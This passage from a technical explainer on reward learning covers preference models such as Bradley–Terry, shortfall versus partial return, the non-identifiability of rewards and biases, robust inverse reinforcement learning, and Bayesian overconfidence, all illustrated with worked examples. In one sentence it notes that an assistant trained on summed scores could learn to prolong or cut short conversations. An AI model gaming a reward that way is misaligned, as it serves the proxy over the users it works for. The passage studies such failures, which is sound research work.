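The lack of extreme rewards in the experiments matters most. Skalse and Abate get their large errors from pairs of rewards such as −949.9 and 1,010. A learner that must choose a single number between 1 and 4, or one of 64 candidates built from ordinary values, can't return such a pair. The experiments therefore support the claim that restricting the possible rewards limits the error, but only when the true reward satisfies the restrictions, as the researchers ensured it did.

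Also, none of the four studies measured the loss from using the inferred reward in an environment with different transition probabilities. Hong and colleagues chose to measure the error in the reward instead, because some new environments can turn a small error into a large loss and nobody knows in advance which environment a learner will face. To test this directly, researchers could let the reward depend freely on the state, the action and the next state, make the assumed discount rate wrong by 0.01, and have the learner plan in unfamiliar streets. The result would depend heavily on which of the many rewards that fit the data the algorithm tends to pick, which the negative theorems don't establish.

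## Does learning from comparisons avoid the problem?

Many reward learners never watch anyone pursue a goal. They show a person two answers from a language model, or two short clips of a robot, and ask which is better. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, developers usually fit a reward to these choices by maximum likelihood, using the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

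This is Boltzmann choice between two options with rewards r_i and r_j, and with β = 1.

If Ada compares two finished answers, the learner doesn't need to know how far ahead she plans, how she discounts the future or where she thinks her actions lead. That removes the mistakes behind two of the negative theorems. But the learner still has to assume a link function between reward and how often she chooses each answer.

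*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) assumes that each answer has a fixed true value, that a rater adds a personal bias to each value, and that the rater picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone.

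Sun and colleagues also point out that the comparison data used in reward modelling are sparse. In one public contest between 130 language models, each model took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average, but in reward modelling each answer typically appears in only one. A neural network therefore has to infer an answer's reward largely from comparisons of other answers.

### Predicting a choice that nobody has made

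Suppose Ada picks cherries over turnips 99% of the time and plums over turnips 98% of the time, but has never chosen between cherries and plums. Under the Bradley–Terry model, her odds of picking cherries over plums are her odds of picking cherries over turnips divided by her odds of picking plums over turnips. Those odds are 99 to 1 and 49 to 1, so the model predicts that she picks cherries over plums at about 2 to 1, or 67% of the time. The table shows how this prediction changes with the rate at which she picks cherries over turnips.

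| Cherries over turnips | Inferred value of cherries (turnips = 0) | Predicted rate of cherries over plums |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.48 | 40% |
| 98% | 3.89 | 50% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 67% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 95% |

A fall of two percentage points, from 99% to 97%, reverses the predicted preference. If Ada's rates were 70% for cherries and 60% for plums, a change of one point in the first would move the prediction by only about one point. Write p for the known rate of cherries over turnips and q for the predicted rate of cherries over plums. Then

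$$\frac{dq}{dp} = \frac{q(1-q)}{p(1-p)}$$

The fraction's denominator is tiny when the known choice is nearly certain, and its numerator is largest when the predicted choice is close to even. At a known rate of 99%, the fraction is 22.

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, by Ziwei Xu and Mohan Kankanhalli, proves that this sensitivity has no upper limit. The proof covers any smooth, symmetric link function that rises from 0 to 1, so replacing the Boltzmann curve with one based on a bell curve wouldn't remove the problem. Xu and Kankanhalli also derive how much of the range is affected. If all pairs of known rates were equally likely, an error in the first rate would more than double in 7% of cases and grow more than tenfold in only 0.3%. But real comparisons aren't spread evenly. Raters will often be nearly unanimous, for example, when they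 compare a dangerous answer with a harmless one.

A small sample or imperfect training can make the known rates wrong, and a false noise model has the same effect. Suppose that without lapses Ada would pick cherries over turnips 99.9% of the time and plums over turnips 98% of the time. Lapses in 2% of her choices lower these rates to 98.9% and 97.0%. From the lowered rates, the model predicts that she would pick cherries over plums 73% of the time, but she would actually do so 94% of the time.

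To see whether language models show the same sensitivity, Xu and Kankanhalli trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model without a separate reward model. In each data set, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time. The rate at which the second beat the third varied from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and no example compared the first with the third. Small changes in the data sometimes moved the model's preferences from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

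However, some of these jumps happened outside the regions where the theory predicts high sensitivity, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to biases in the language model and difficulties in training. Another possible reason is that DPO scores each answer relative to its question, and "a dog or a bird?" is a different question from "a dog or a cat?". The formula doesn't require the scores for one question to agree with those for another, so the test partly measures how the network generalises.

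Xu and Kankanhalli see a trade-off between modeling strong preferences faithfully and keeping predictions stable, since predictions become more stable when a developer models those preferences as weaker than they are. They also show that models of longer rankings have smaller sensitive regions, though rankings cost more to collect. The simplest solution in Ada's case would be to offer her a choice between cherries and plums, but people can't compare every pair of answers a language model might give.

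### Do people judge the reward or the decisions?

When people compare clips of behaviour, their view of the future matters again. Most methods assume that people compare the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards collected during each clip. Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the shop, with no discounting. In one clip it takes two steps towards the shop, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either, although most people would surely prefer the first.

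Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this quantity regret, but it is different from the loss caused by acting on a wrong reward, so "shortfall" is clearer here. If actions have certain outcomes, the shortfall of a clip is

$$V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\text{partial return} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

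where V\* is the best total reward available from a state. If the robot starts five steps from the shop, V\* is −5. The first clip ends three steps away, so its shortfall is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its shortfall is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting these into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the rewards predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time. If outcomes are partly random, the shortfall leaves out luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

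Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who drove a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each step cost 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Some squares had coins, which added 1, or roadblocks, which subtracted 1. The researchers explained these rewards as dollars and let people drive the van. Each person then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who seemed not to have understood the task, the researchers had 1,812 judgements from 50 people.

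| Model of how people choose | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Shortfall | 0.57 | 57% |

The shortfall model predicts the judgements better, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Some of this is unavoidable, because people could rate two clips as equally good, and no model can have a loss below 0.69 on such an answer. More direct evidence that people look beyond the partial return comes from pairs with the same difference in partial return, where people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed.

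The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With about 18 to 90 judgements, the shortfall model led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the partial-return model did, but with 180 or more, both always did. This comparison favours the partial-return model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of judgements solely to help it. Without that batch, the partial-return model produced a policy worse than moving at random. The study also used a single task in which outcomes didn't depend on chance, so it can't show whether people discount luck.

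### Mistaking one kind of judgement for the other

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what happens if people judge by shortfall but the learner assumes partial return. The learner then estimates the *optimal advantage* of each action and treats it as a reward:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the best action available. On Ada's walk, the road is worth 10 and the park route 9, so taking the road has an advantage of 0 and entering the park has an advantage of −1. Once she is in the park, both paths have an advantage of 0.

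With perfect estimates, the mistake is harmless in the same streets. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less. The highest possible total is therefore 0, and only a policy that always takes a best action achieves it. Simulated agents learned faster from these scores than from the true reward, because each score already reflects the action's long-run effect.

The scores are less useful if the streets change. Suppose roadworks make the road take three steps instead of one. At γ = 0.9, the road is now worth 8.1 to Ada, less than the park route's 9. A learner that has inferred her reward of 10 for reaching the shop can calculate this. A learner that treats advantages as rewards still has a score of 0 for taking the road and −1 for entering the park. If it assigns 0 to the extra steps, it still recommends the road.

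Estimates can also be too high or too low by the same amount at every step. We can't detect this error from comparisons between clips of equal length, because adding the same number to every step's reward doesn't change the predicted choice. But the error can determine whether a robot ever finishes its task. If every estimate is 0.1 too high, a four-step walk around the block whose steps each have a true advantage of 0 earns a reward of 0.4, and the robot can repeat it forever. If the estimates are too low, the robot may end the task as soon as possible, even by crashing.

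Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small gridworlds, with simulated people who judged by shortfall. They compared a learner that treated the scores as rewards with one that took the highest-scoring action. The two performed equally well in all but 75 runs. In 73 of those, the total score around the best loop correctly predicted which learner did better. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 per step, moved the best score in each state closer to 0 but didn't fully remove the bias. Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistake isn't ruinous on average, but they warn against relying on the partial-return model because it often makes an agent seek or avoid the end of a task for no good reason.

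For a language model, a whole answer usually counts as one step. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that this effectively removes the difference between the two preference models, since both give the same scores. The difference returns if a developer adds up scores over a conversation. Comparisons between answers to the same message leave the overall level of the scores arbitrary, so an assistant trained on the sum could learn to prolong conversations or cut them short.

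Researchers haven't agreed on a replacement for partial return. *RoDiF* (2026), which trains robots from unreliable human feedback, uses advantages. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and shortfall, arguing that people do consider what happens after a clip but that the shortfall model assumes too much. People may also care about things that neither model includes. In some comparisons of robot clips in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most of the five volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tries to change how people choose instead of changing the model, for example by showing them each clip's partial return or shortfall while they choose.

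### When is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly. If a system generates ten answers and shows the user the one with the highest reward, any increasing transformation of the true reward picks the same answer. The exact link function then matters much less, as long as raters are right more often when the difference in value is larger, which is true under both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models. Sun and colleagues therefore propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer wins its comparison, and they tested this classifier in more than 12,000 runs.

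Ranking isn't enough when developers train the language model itself with the usual penalty for moving away from an earlier version. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the best trained model gives answer y to question x with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose there are two questions with two possible answers each, and the old model picks between them at random. On the first question the answers are worth 4 and 0, and on the second they are worth 6 and 5. A reward model infers 1 and 0 for the first question, and 6 and 2 for the second. It has all four answers in the right order, so it would always pick the better of two. But with λ = 2, the results of training are different:

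| Rewards used in training | Better answer to question 1 | Better answer to question 2 | Total gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 88% | 62% | 1.65 |
| Inferred | 62% | 88% | 0.87 |

Training on the inferred rewards loses nearly half the gain, because the model changes most on the question where the choice of answer matters least. Both trained models are equally far from the old one, so a fixed limit on that distance wouldn't help. Kallus shows that under such a limit, adding a constant to all the rewards for one question or rescaling every reward doesn't alter the trained model, but other changes to the intervals between rewards can.

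Kallus also measured the damage from a wrong link function. In the simulations, the true link function was an average of two shifted Boltzmann curves. At the largest shift, an option with an advantage of 1 wins 56% of comparisons and one with an advantage of 2 wins 94%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to only these two rates would infer that the second advantage is more than eleven times as large as the first, instead of twice. With 1,000 comparisons per run, DPO did well when the Boltzmann curve was correct and got steadily worse as the shift grew. A method that estimates the link function from the data did best at every setting. DPO showed a similar decline in a test on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. That test is weak evidence about real raters because it had only four repetitions and used another reward model in place of human judgement.

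The size of the intervals can also affect training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) distinguishes a reward model's accuracy, which depends only on how it ranks answers, from its reward variance, which depends on how far apart it scores the answers the language model is likely to give. Common training methods adjust the language model in proportion to these differences in score, so a reward model that ranks the likely answers perfectly but scores them almost equally gives the language model little to learn from.

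Even the order of the inferred rewards can be wrong when the comparisons come from people who want different things. Suppose three quarters of users prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of reward, and the rest prefer B by 5. Each user follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. On average, B is worth 0.5 more, but A wins 55% of the comparisons, because users who strongly prefer B can do no more than choose it every time. A learner that pools the data therefore ranks A above B, and more comparisons won't correct this. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that developers can't sort users into groups and fit a reward to each, because the data don't identify the users and some may provide only a single comparison.

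## Can the learner infer human error instead of assuming it?

Every method so far starts with an assumption about how people err, and any such assumption will be partly false. To avoid assuming the errors, the learner would have to infer them along with the reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate the two.

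They call the human model a *planner*. A planner p turns a reward R into a policy π, so the learner has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π. Suppose Ada takes cherries whenever the shop has them, plums if it doesn't, and turnips only when there is nothing else. At least three pairs fit:

| Explanation | Cherries, plums, turnips | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 3, 2, 0 | takes the food with the highest reward |
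| Perverse | −3, −2, 0 | takes the food with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0, 0, 0 | follows the rule "cherries, then plums, then turnips" |

All three explanations predict the same choices on every future day, but a learner that believed the perverse one would bring Ada turnips. The Boltzmann formula has the same ambiguity if β can be negative, because β = −1 with the perverse rewards gives the same choice rates as β = 1 with the rational ones.

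Every reward function R fits the person's policy π, because for any R there is a planner (a mapping from rewards to policies) that ignores R and produces π. More data can't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation.

A learner with no other information can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously either. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the learner must give Ada cherries or turnips. If cherries are worth −1 to her and turnips 1, always giving her cherries loses 2 compared with giving her turnips. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average whichever food is worth 1 and whichever −1, and no policy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that for any policy, some reward makes the regret (the loss compared with the best policy) at least half of the largest possible regret.

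### Does simplicity pick out the right pair?

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits gives a program for the behaviour, which applies the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour.
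2. A few extra instructions turn that shortest program into the indifferent pair. A few others turn it into a person who gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does, and who therefore never errs.
3. These degenerate pairs are therefore almost as short as any pair can be.
4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes hardly any extra code, so the true pair and its perverse opposite are about equally simple.

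The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which steps such as reversing a sign are short, because someone could invent a language in which the true pair is a single symbol. Penalising complexity only in the reward doesn't help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest reward. Penalising complexity only in the planner favours the pair in which the person wants whatever she does. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the indifferent pair either.

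Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove that the degenerate pairs are simpler than the true one. Their main evidence is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

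This evidence shows that the true pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. The shortest program for Ada's behaviour may well contain her wishes and her biases, in which case the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the true one. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so ten extra bits would favour the true pair by about 1,000 to 1. Physics has a similar problem, since a "law" that lists everything that ever happens would fit all the evidence, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. However, a physicist who only wants predictions can use any theory that fits, while a value learner needs the right division into wishes and errors, and the shortest program for a human brain may not divide that way.

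The perverse pair is harder to dismiss because "take the lowest" is just as short as "take the highest". Which of the two pairs comes out a few bits shorter depends on the programming language, which would be a strange basis for deciding what Ada wants.

Another reply is that people regularly infer each other's wishes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they didn't get from observation alone. These are beliefs about which wishes are likely and what behaviour is reasonable. A rule against perverse people would exclude the perverse pair. But excluding the degenerate pairs one by one would still leave pairs that combine them, with one explanation in some situations and another elsewhere.

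Observing the person's internal reasoning might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and judge from his confidence that he will win. Her call fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. Her reasoning would reveal which is true, but only to someone who already knew which parts of it represented the cards and which represented his confidence.

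### Learning the bias from tasks with known rewards

One way to supply the missing information is to watch people in tasks where the learner knows what they want, such as games with a published score. Shah and colleagues tried this with a neural network that imitates a standard planning algorithm. They first trained the network to predict a person's policy from the map and the known rewards. Then they froze the network and, for new maps, adjusted the rewards until the predicted policy matched the observed one. This requires the person to plan the same way in both sets of tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

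Their other method doesn't need known rewards but assumes that people are close to optimal. It starts with a network trained on a simulated perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour.

They tested both methods on 14-by-14 gridworlds with seven rewarding or harmful squares. The simulated people were of six kinds: an optimal one, a short-sighted one, two who discounted the future inconsistently, and two who were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each kind also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The learner was given 8,000 policies from each person, and in the first method it was also given the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows the reward a perfect planner earned by acting on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

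| Method | People without noise | People with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann noise | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network, starts near optimal and adapts | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network, adapts without that start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planner, no learned bias | 96 | 48 | 72 |

On average, learning the bias worked better than either fixed assumption. But when the method without known rewards did not start by assuming a near-optimal human, the rewards it inferred were almost worthless, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would predict.

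The network limited Shah and colleagues' method because it only approximates good planning. When the person was optimal, an exact planner recovered rewards worth 98% of the maximum, against 87% for the network that learned from known rewards. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, but their results are more mixed. The exact planner did better with every noiseless person but far worse with most of the noisy ones. They tested only one exact planner, so the results don't show how well one that allowed for the noise would have done. The task was also rather forgiving, since a learner that found the best square could go there and stay.

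The same experiment shows that accurate prediction can reveal little about reward. Shah and colleagues moved the walls and asked each method to predict what the optimal person would do next. High scores were hard to reach because many squares have several equally good moves. The network that adapted without a near-optimal start predicted best, with 72% correct, but acting on its inferred rewards earned only 3% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted only 26% of the moves, but acting on its inferred rewards earned 98%.

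#### Skipping the human model

*Supervised Reward Inference* uses known rewards more directly. It trains one network to condense a few demonstrations into a summary of the task and another to predict the reward of any state from that summary, instead of learning how a reward produces behaviour and then working backwards. The states labelled with rewards needn't appear in the demonstrations, so a developer can choose states that the robot will encounter later. The method came close to the maximum score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark, which suggests that the behaviour contained enough information to infer the reward and that the planning network lost some of it.

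Given unlimited data, a flexible enough network predicts the average reward among all the training tasks that could have produced the same behaviour. This average is enough for planning in a known environment, because a policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of rewards. The policy that does best on the average reward therefore also does best on average over the possible rewards.

But the average depends on who was in the training data. Suppose that 90% of the regular park walkers in the data enjoyed the park, with a reward of 2 for entering, and 10% went from habit, with a reward of 0. The learner predicts a reward of 1.8 for anyone who usually walks through the park. It therefore values the park route at 1.8 + 9 = 10.8 and recommends it over the road, which is worth 10. If developers use the learner in a town where the proportions are reversed, the correct average is 0.2 and the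 road is better on average. The learner would still recommend the park, and 90% of these walkers would get 1 less reward per walk than on the road.

*Supervised Reward Inference* therefore assumes that people err in the same way in training and in use, rather than assuming how they err. It also requires training tasks whose true rewards are known, so it is open to the earlier doubt about whether people err in the same way with assigned goals as with their own.

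#### Taking the reward as known

If the reward is known throughout, the learner can concentrate on the bias. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model drivers who notice only some of the objects around them. A driver picks a set of objects C to attend to and then plans perfectly as if nothing else existed. The probability of each set is

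$$P(C) \propto \exp\Big(V(C) - |C| + \sum_i \lambda_i\, n_i(C)\Big)$$

V(C) is the true value of the resulting plan, |C| is the number of objects in the set, and n_i(C) is the number of objects of type i. The weight λ_i is the driver's bias towards noticing that type, and the learner must estimate these weights.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers in a small grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and gave the learner 125 drives from each. It recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but did worse on parked cars. Reaching the goal earned 100 and hitting a parked car lost 100, so overlooking a car in the way could lower V by about 200. The bias weights ranged only from −50 to 50, so a driver would usually notice such a car whatever her bias, and her driving would give little evidence of that bias. They then simulated 215 drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by the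 driverless-car company Waymo. The learner recovered their biases from 80 drives each, or about 12 minutes of driving.

They also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain a driver who tended to overlook ice. They started with the true reward and fitted a bonus for driving on ice, the noise levels and the discount rate. The driver had crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the best-fitting IRL policy mostly crossed only one, drove more erratically and sometimes missed the goal. A poor fit like this can at least show a developer that the human model is wrong.

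These tests favour the method, because Banerjee and colleagues generated the behaviour from the same model that the learner then fitted, and used no human drivers. They also specified in advance which kinds of bias the learner should look for. The method takes the reward as given, so it can't yet infer what people want. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring the reward and the bias together to future work.

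### Guarding against an unknown mismatch

A learner can also leave part of the error unknown and try to limit the damage. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner whose actions have different effects from the expert's, such as a driverless car that learns from someone driving another model. This mismatch is between environments and isn't a human mistake, but a learner that doesn't know about it can mistake an outcome the expert got by bad luck for one the expert wanted.

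Suppose an expert chooses between a path to a good place, worth 1 on every later step, and a path to a bad place, worth −1 on every later step. Her ground is icy, so she ends up in the bad place 10% of the time even though she always takes the good path. The learner's ground is dry. A standard entropy learner tries to visit each place as often as she did, which on dry ground requires choosing the bad path 10% of the time. At γ = 0.9, it earns 7.2 instead of the possible 9.

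In Viano and colleagues' method, an imaginary opponent takes control on a fixed share of steps and makes the worst possible move. If the developer sets this share to 10%, the opponent explains all the visits to the bad place, so the learner always chooses the good path and earns 9. At 5%, the learner still chooses the bad path about 5% of the time and earns about 8. The method resembles the allowance for lapses in some preference learners and has the same weakness, because someone has to choose the share.

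For the standard method, they prove that the loss caused by the mismatch is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d(T^L,T^E)$$

|R|max is the largest reward in absolute size. The distance d compares the learner's transition probabilities with the expert's: for each action in each state it adds up the differences over all outcomes, and then it takes the largest total. Because the learner copies how often the expert visits each state, it earns exactly what she earned. The loss is therefore the difference between the best possible totals in the two environments, which is small if the environments are similar.

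This need not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem that any error in the transition probabilities can lead to a badly wrong reward, because Viano and colleagues measure how well the learned policy does in the learner's own environment, not whether the inferred reward is right or would work anywhere else. They also assume that rewards depend only on the state and that the learner can visit each state as often as the expert does.

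The robust method has a weaker guarantee than the standard method. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and an opponent in control 10% of the time, its limit on the loss is 20 higher. That equals the difference between the best and worst possible total rewards, so in this case the guarantee rules out no possible loss. The method still loses nothing in the example above.

The case for the robust method therefore rests mostly on experiments. Viano and colleagues used five grid environments in which the expert's moves had random effects up to 20% of the time and the learner's up to 10%. The standard method got steadily worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust one stayed close to the ideal policy, though it sometimes did slightly worse when the expert's environment had little noise. Their main comparison favors the robust method because it uses the best-performing of four opponent strengths.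 A developer who didn't know the true reward couldn't choose the strength that way.

### Returning a set of rewards

The remaining methods assume less about how people err. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require only an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with perfect behaviour. The learner keeps every reward under which no demonstrator exceeds their limit. All the demonstrators must share one true reward, but their mistakes can take any form.

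Kim and colleagues scale the rewards so that none is negative and they add up to 1. Ada's values for cherries, plums and turnips become 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Suppose a neighbour with the same tastes takes cherries half the time and turnips the other half. She averages 0.3, which is 0.3 less than she would get by always taking cherries. If the learner knows that her loss is at most 0.3, it can rule out the reward (0.4, 0.6, 0), under which she would lose 0.4. It can't rule out (0, 0.5, 0.5), under which she would lose only 0.25. So the learner can rule out some false rewards even when the demonstrator is bad, provided it knows how bad she is.

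The limit also rules out the perverse explanation. If turnips were the best food and cherries the worst, someone who always took cherries would lose far more reward than any sensible limit allows. Kim and colleagues thus replace the vague assumption that people do fairly well with a numerical limit on how much reward they lose.

Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of rewards or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that it must shrink if the new person has a low enough limit and spends enough time on actions nobody had taken before. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 100 combinations of state and action and the new one spends 20% of her time on other combinations, a limit below 0.002 is enough. This is less strict than it looks, because the rewards add up to 1 across more than 100 combinations, so the average reward is below 0.01.

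They also prove that the optimal policy does well under every reward left in the set if either of two conditions holds. The first is that some average of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and their limits are small. The second is that the demonstrators together rule out every reward under which the optimal policy does badly, even if none of them is near-optimal. They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a substantial error however good the demonstrations are. The new method performed better in their own tests, which used gridworlds and language model fine-tuning.

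A set that passes this test may still be of little use because, as under the optimality model, no behaviour can rule out a reward that values all three foods equally. Under that reward, the optimal policy and eating turnips every day are both among the best policies. To act, the learner needs a further rule for choosing a reward from the set, and Kim and colleagues propose some.

The limits are also hard to obtain, because measuring how much someone loses requires knowing the true reward. A limit that is too high makes the set larger than necessary, but one that is too low excludes the true reward. If the developer sets the neighbour's limit at 0.2 when she loses 0.3, the learner rejects Ada's true reward, and every reward that remains gives turnips a positive value.

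### How much does a Boltzmann assumption add?

The earlier results about beginners in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* show how much a stronger assumption can add. The weaker assumption, that a beginner's average loss per choice shrinks to zero, already rules out a perverse person, who would keep losing. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who copies the beginner's latest choice loses at most 1 more in total than she does. In a problem with several states, the observer loses at most 1 more for each state.

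But the observer may never learn the rest of Ada's reward. If she takes cherries every day, cherries could be worth 1 to her and the other two foods 0, or all three could be worth 1/3. The Euclidean distance between these two rewards is 0.82, so any guess is at least 0.41 away from one of them, however many days the observer watches.

The stronger assumption is that Ada is Boltzmann-rational with a known β and that her estimates of the rewards gradually become accurate. An observer who knows the total of the rewards can then infer each one from her overall choice rates. After n choices among k options, with probability at least 1 − ε, the error in every reward is at most

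$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{2}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2kn/\varepsilon)}{n}} + \frac{f(n)}{n}\right)$$

Here κ is the smaller of the true and observed rates at which she chooses her least frequent option, and f(n) is an upper bound on the sum of the errors in her own estimates so far.

Suppose Ada already knows her tastes, so that f is 0, and the foods are worth 3, 2 and 0 to her. With β = 1, she takes turnips 3.5% of the time. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the error is 3.0 after 10,000 choices, which is as large as the difference in value between her favourite and least favourite foods. After a million choices, it is 0.35. The bound is very loose, since the typical error after 10,000 choices would be nearer 0.05. If Ada had still been learning her tastes, and the errors in her estimates had added up to 100 over those 10,000 choices, the bound would be about 0.28 higher, because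 the observer still counts her early mistakes.

The Boltzmann assumption adds so much information because it lets the observer use Ada's mistakes as evidence of how strong her preferences are. But if she takes turnips on 3.5% of days only because they are by the door, the observer will still infer the strength of a preference from that rate, and the bound no longer applies.

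## Can a value learner tell that its human model is wrong?

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every reward it considers and updates these probabilities with each observation, so it can report its uncertainty. This works well when the human model is right. For example, the robot that saw a literal Ada on the pavement ended up with a probability of only two-thirds that the grass was forbidden. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that a single action can never make a learner certain of the true goal if every action that is best for that goal is also best for another.

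A learner with a false human model won't necessarily stay unsure in the same way, because it calculates its probabilities as if the model were true. The probabilities account for uncertainty about the reward but not for the chance that the model is wrong.

### Confidence in the wrong answer

The large bag of cherries is worth 8 to Ada, who is distracted on 2% of days. After 10,000 offers, a learner that ignores these lapses will typically estimate a value of about 4.56, with a standard error of 0.1. Its 95% interval runs from 4.4 to 4.8, and the true value is about 35 standard errors away. After a million offers, the interval is ten times narrower but still centred near 4.56.

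*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that a Bayesian learner with a false model eventually confines its beliefs to a limited set of parameter values. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that when one parameter setting fits best, those beliefs approach a bell curve around the maximum-likelihood estimate. The curve narrows towards the setting with the smallest KL divergence from the actual behaviour. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves a version of this result for models whose log-probabilities are concave, as they are for Ada's choices between bags.

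If several wrong answers fit equally well, the learner may never settle on one. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, that Ada prefers cherries to plums by 1 or plums to cherries by 1, when she is indifferent. After 10,000 choices, there is a 93% chance that she has chosen one fruit at least 10 more times than the other. At β = 1, the learner's odds that she prefers that fruit are then at least e^10 (about 22,000) to 1. The other fruit will eventually take the lead, and the learner will then become just as sure that she prefers that one.

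The width of the interval can be wrong too. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, the learner estimates an average and assumes that the measurements have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is actually 2, its 95% interval contains the true average only 67% of the time, however many measurements it has. *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews ways to correct such errors. These methods usually aim to estimate the best-fitting parameters, so a corrected interval for Ada's cherries would still centre on 4.56.

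*True and Pseudo True Parameters* (2026) constructs intervals that are meant to contain the true value. They are also centred on the best-fitting value, but they widen as the model fits the data worse. The guarantee holds on average over certain assumptions about how the model might be wrong. The intervals can't help with the large bag, because the model fits that data perfectly.

### Errors that leave no trace

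Ada takes the large bag 98.97% of the time. Someone who never lapses and values the bag at 4.56 would take it equally often. If each day is independent of the others, the two people's choices have the same probability distribution, so no test on these choices can tell them apart.

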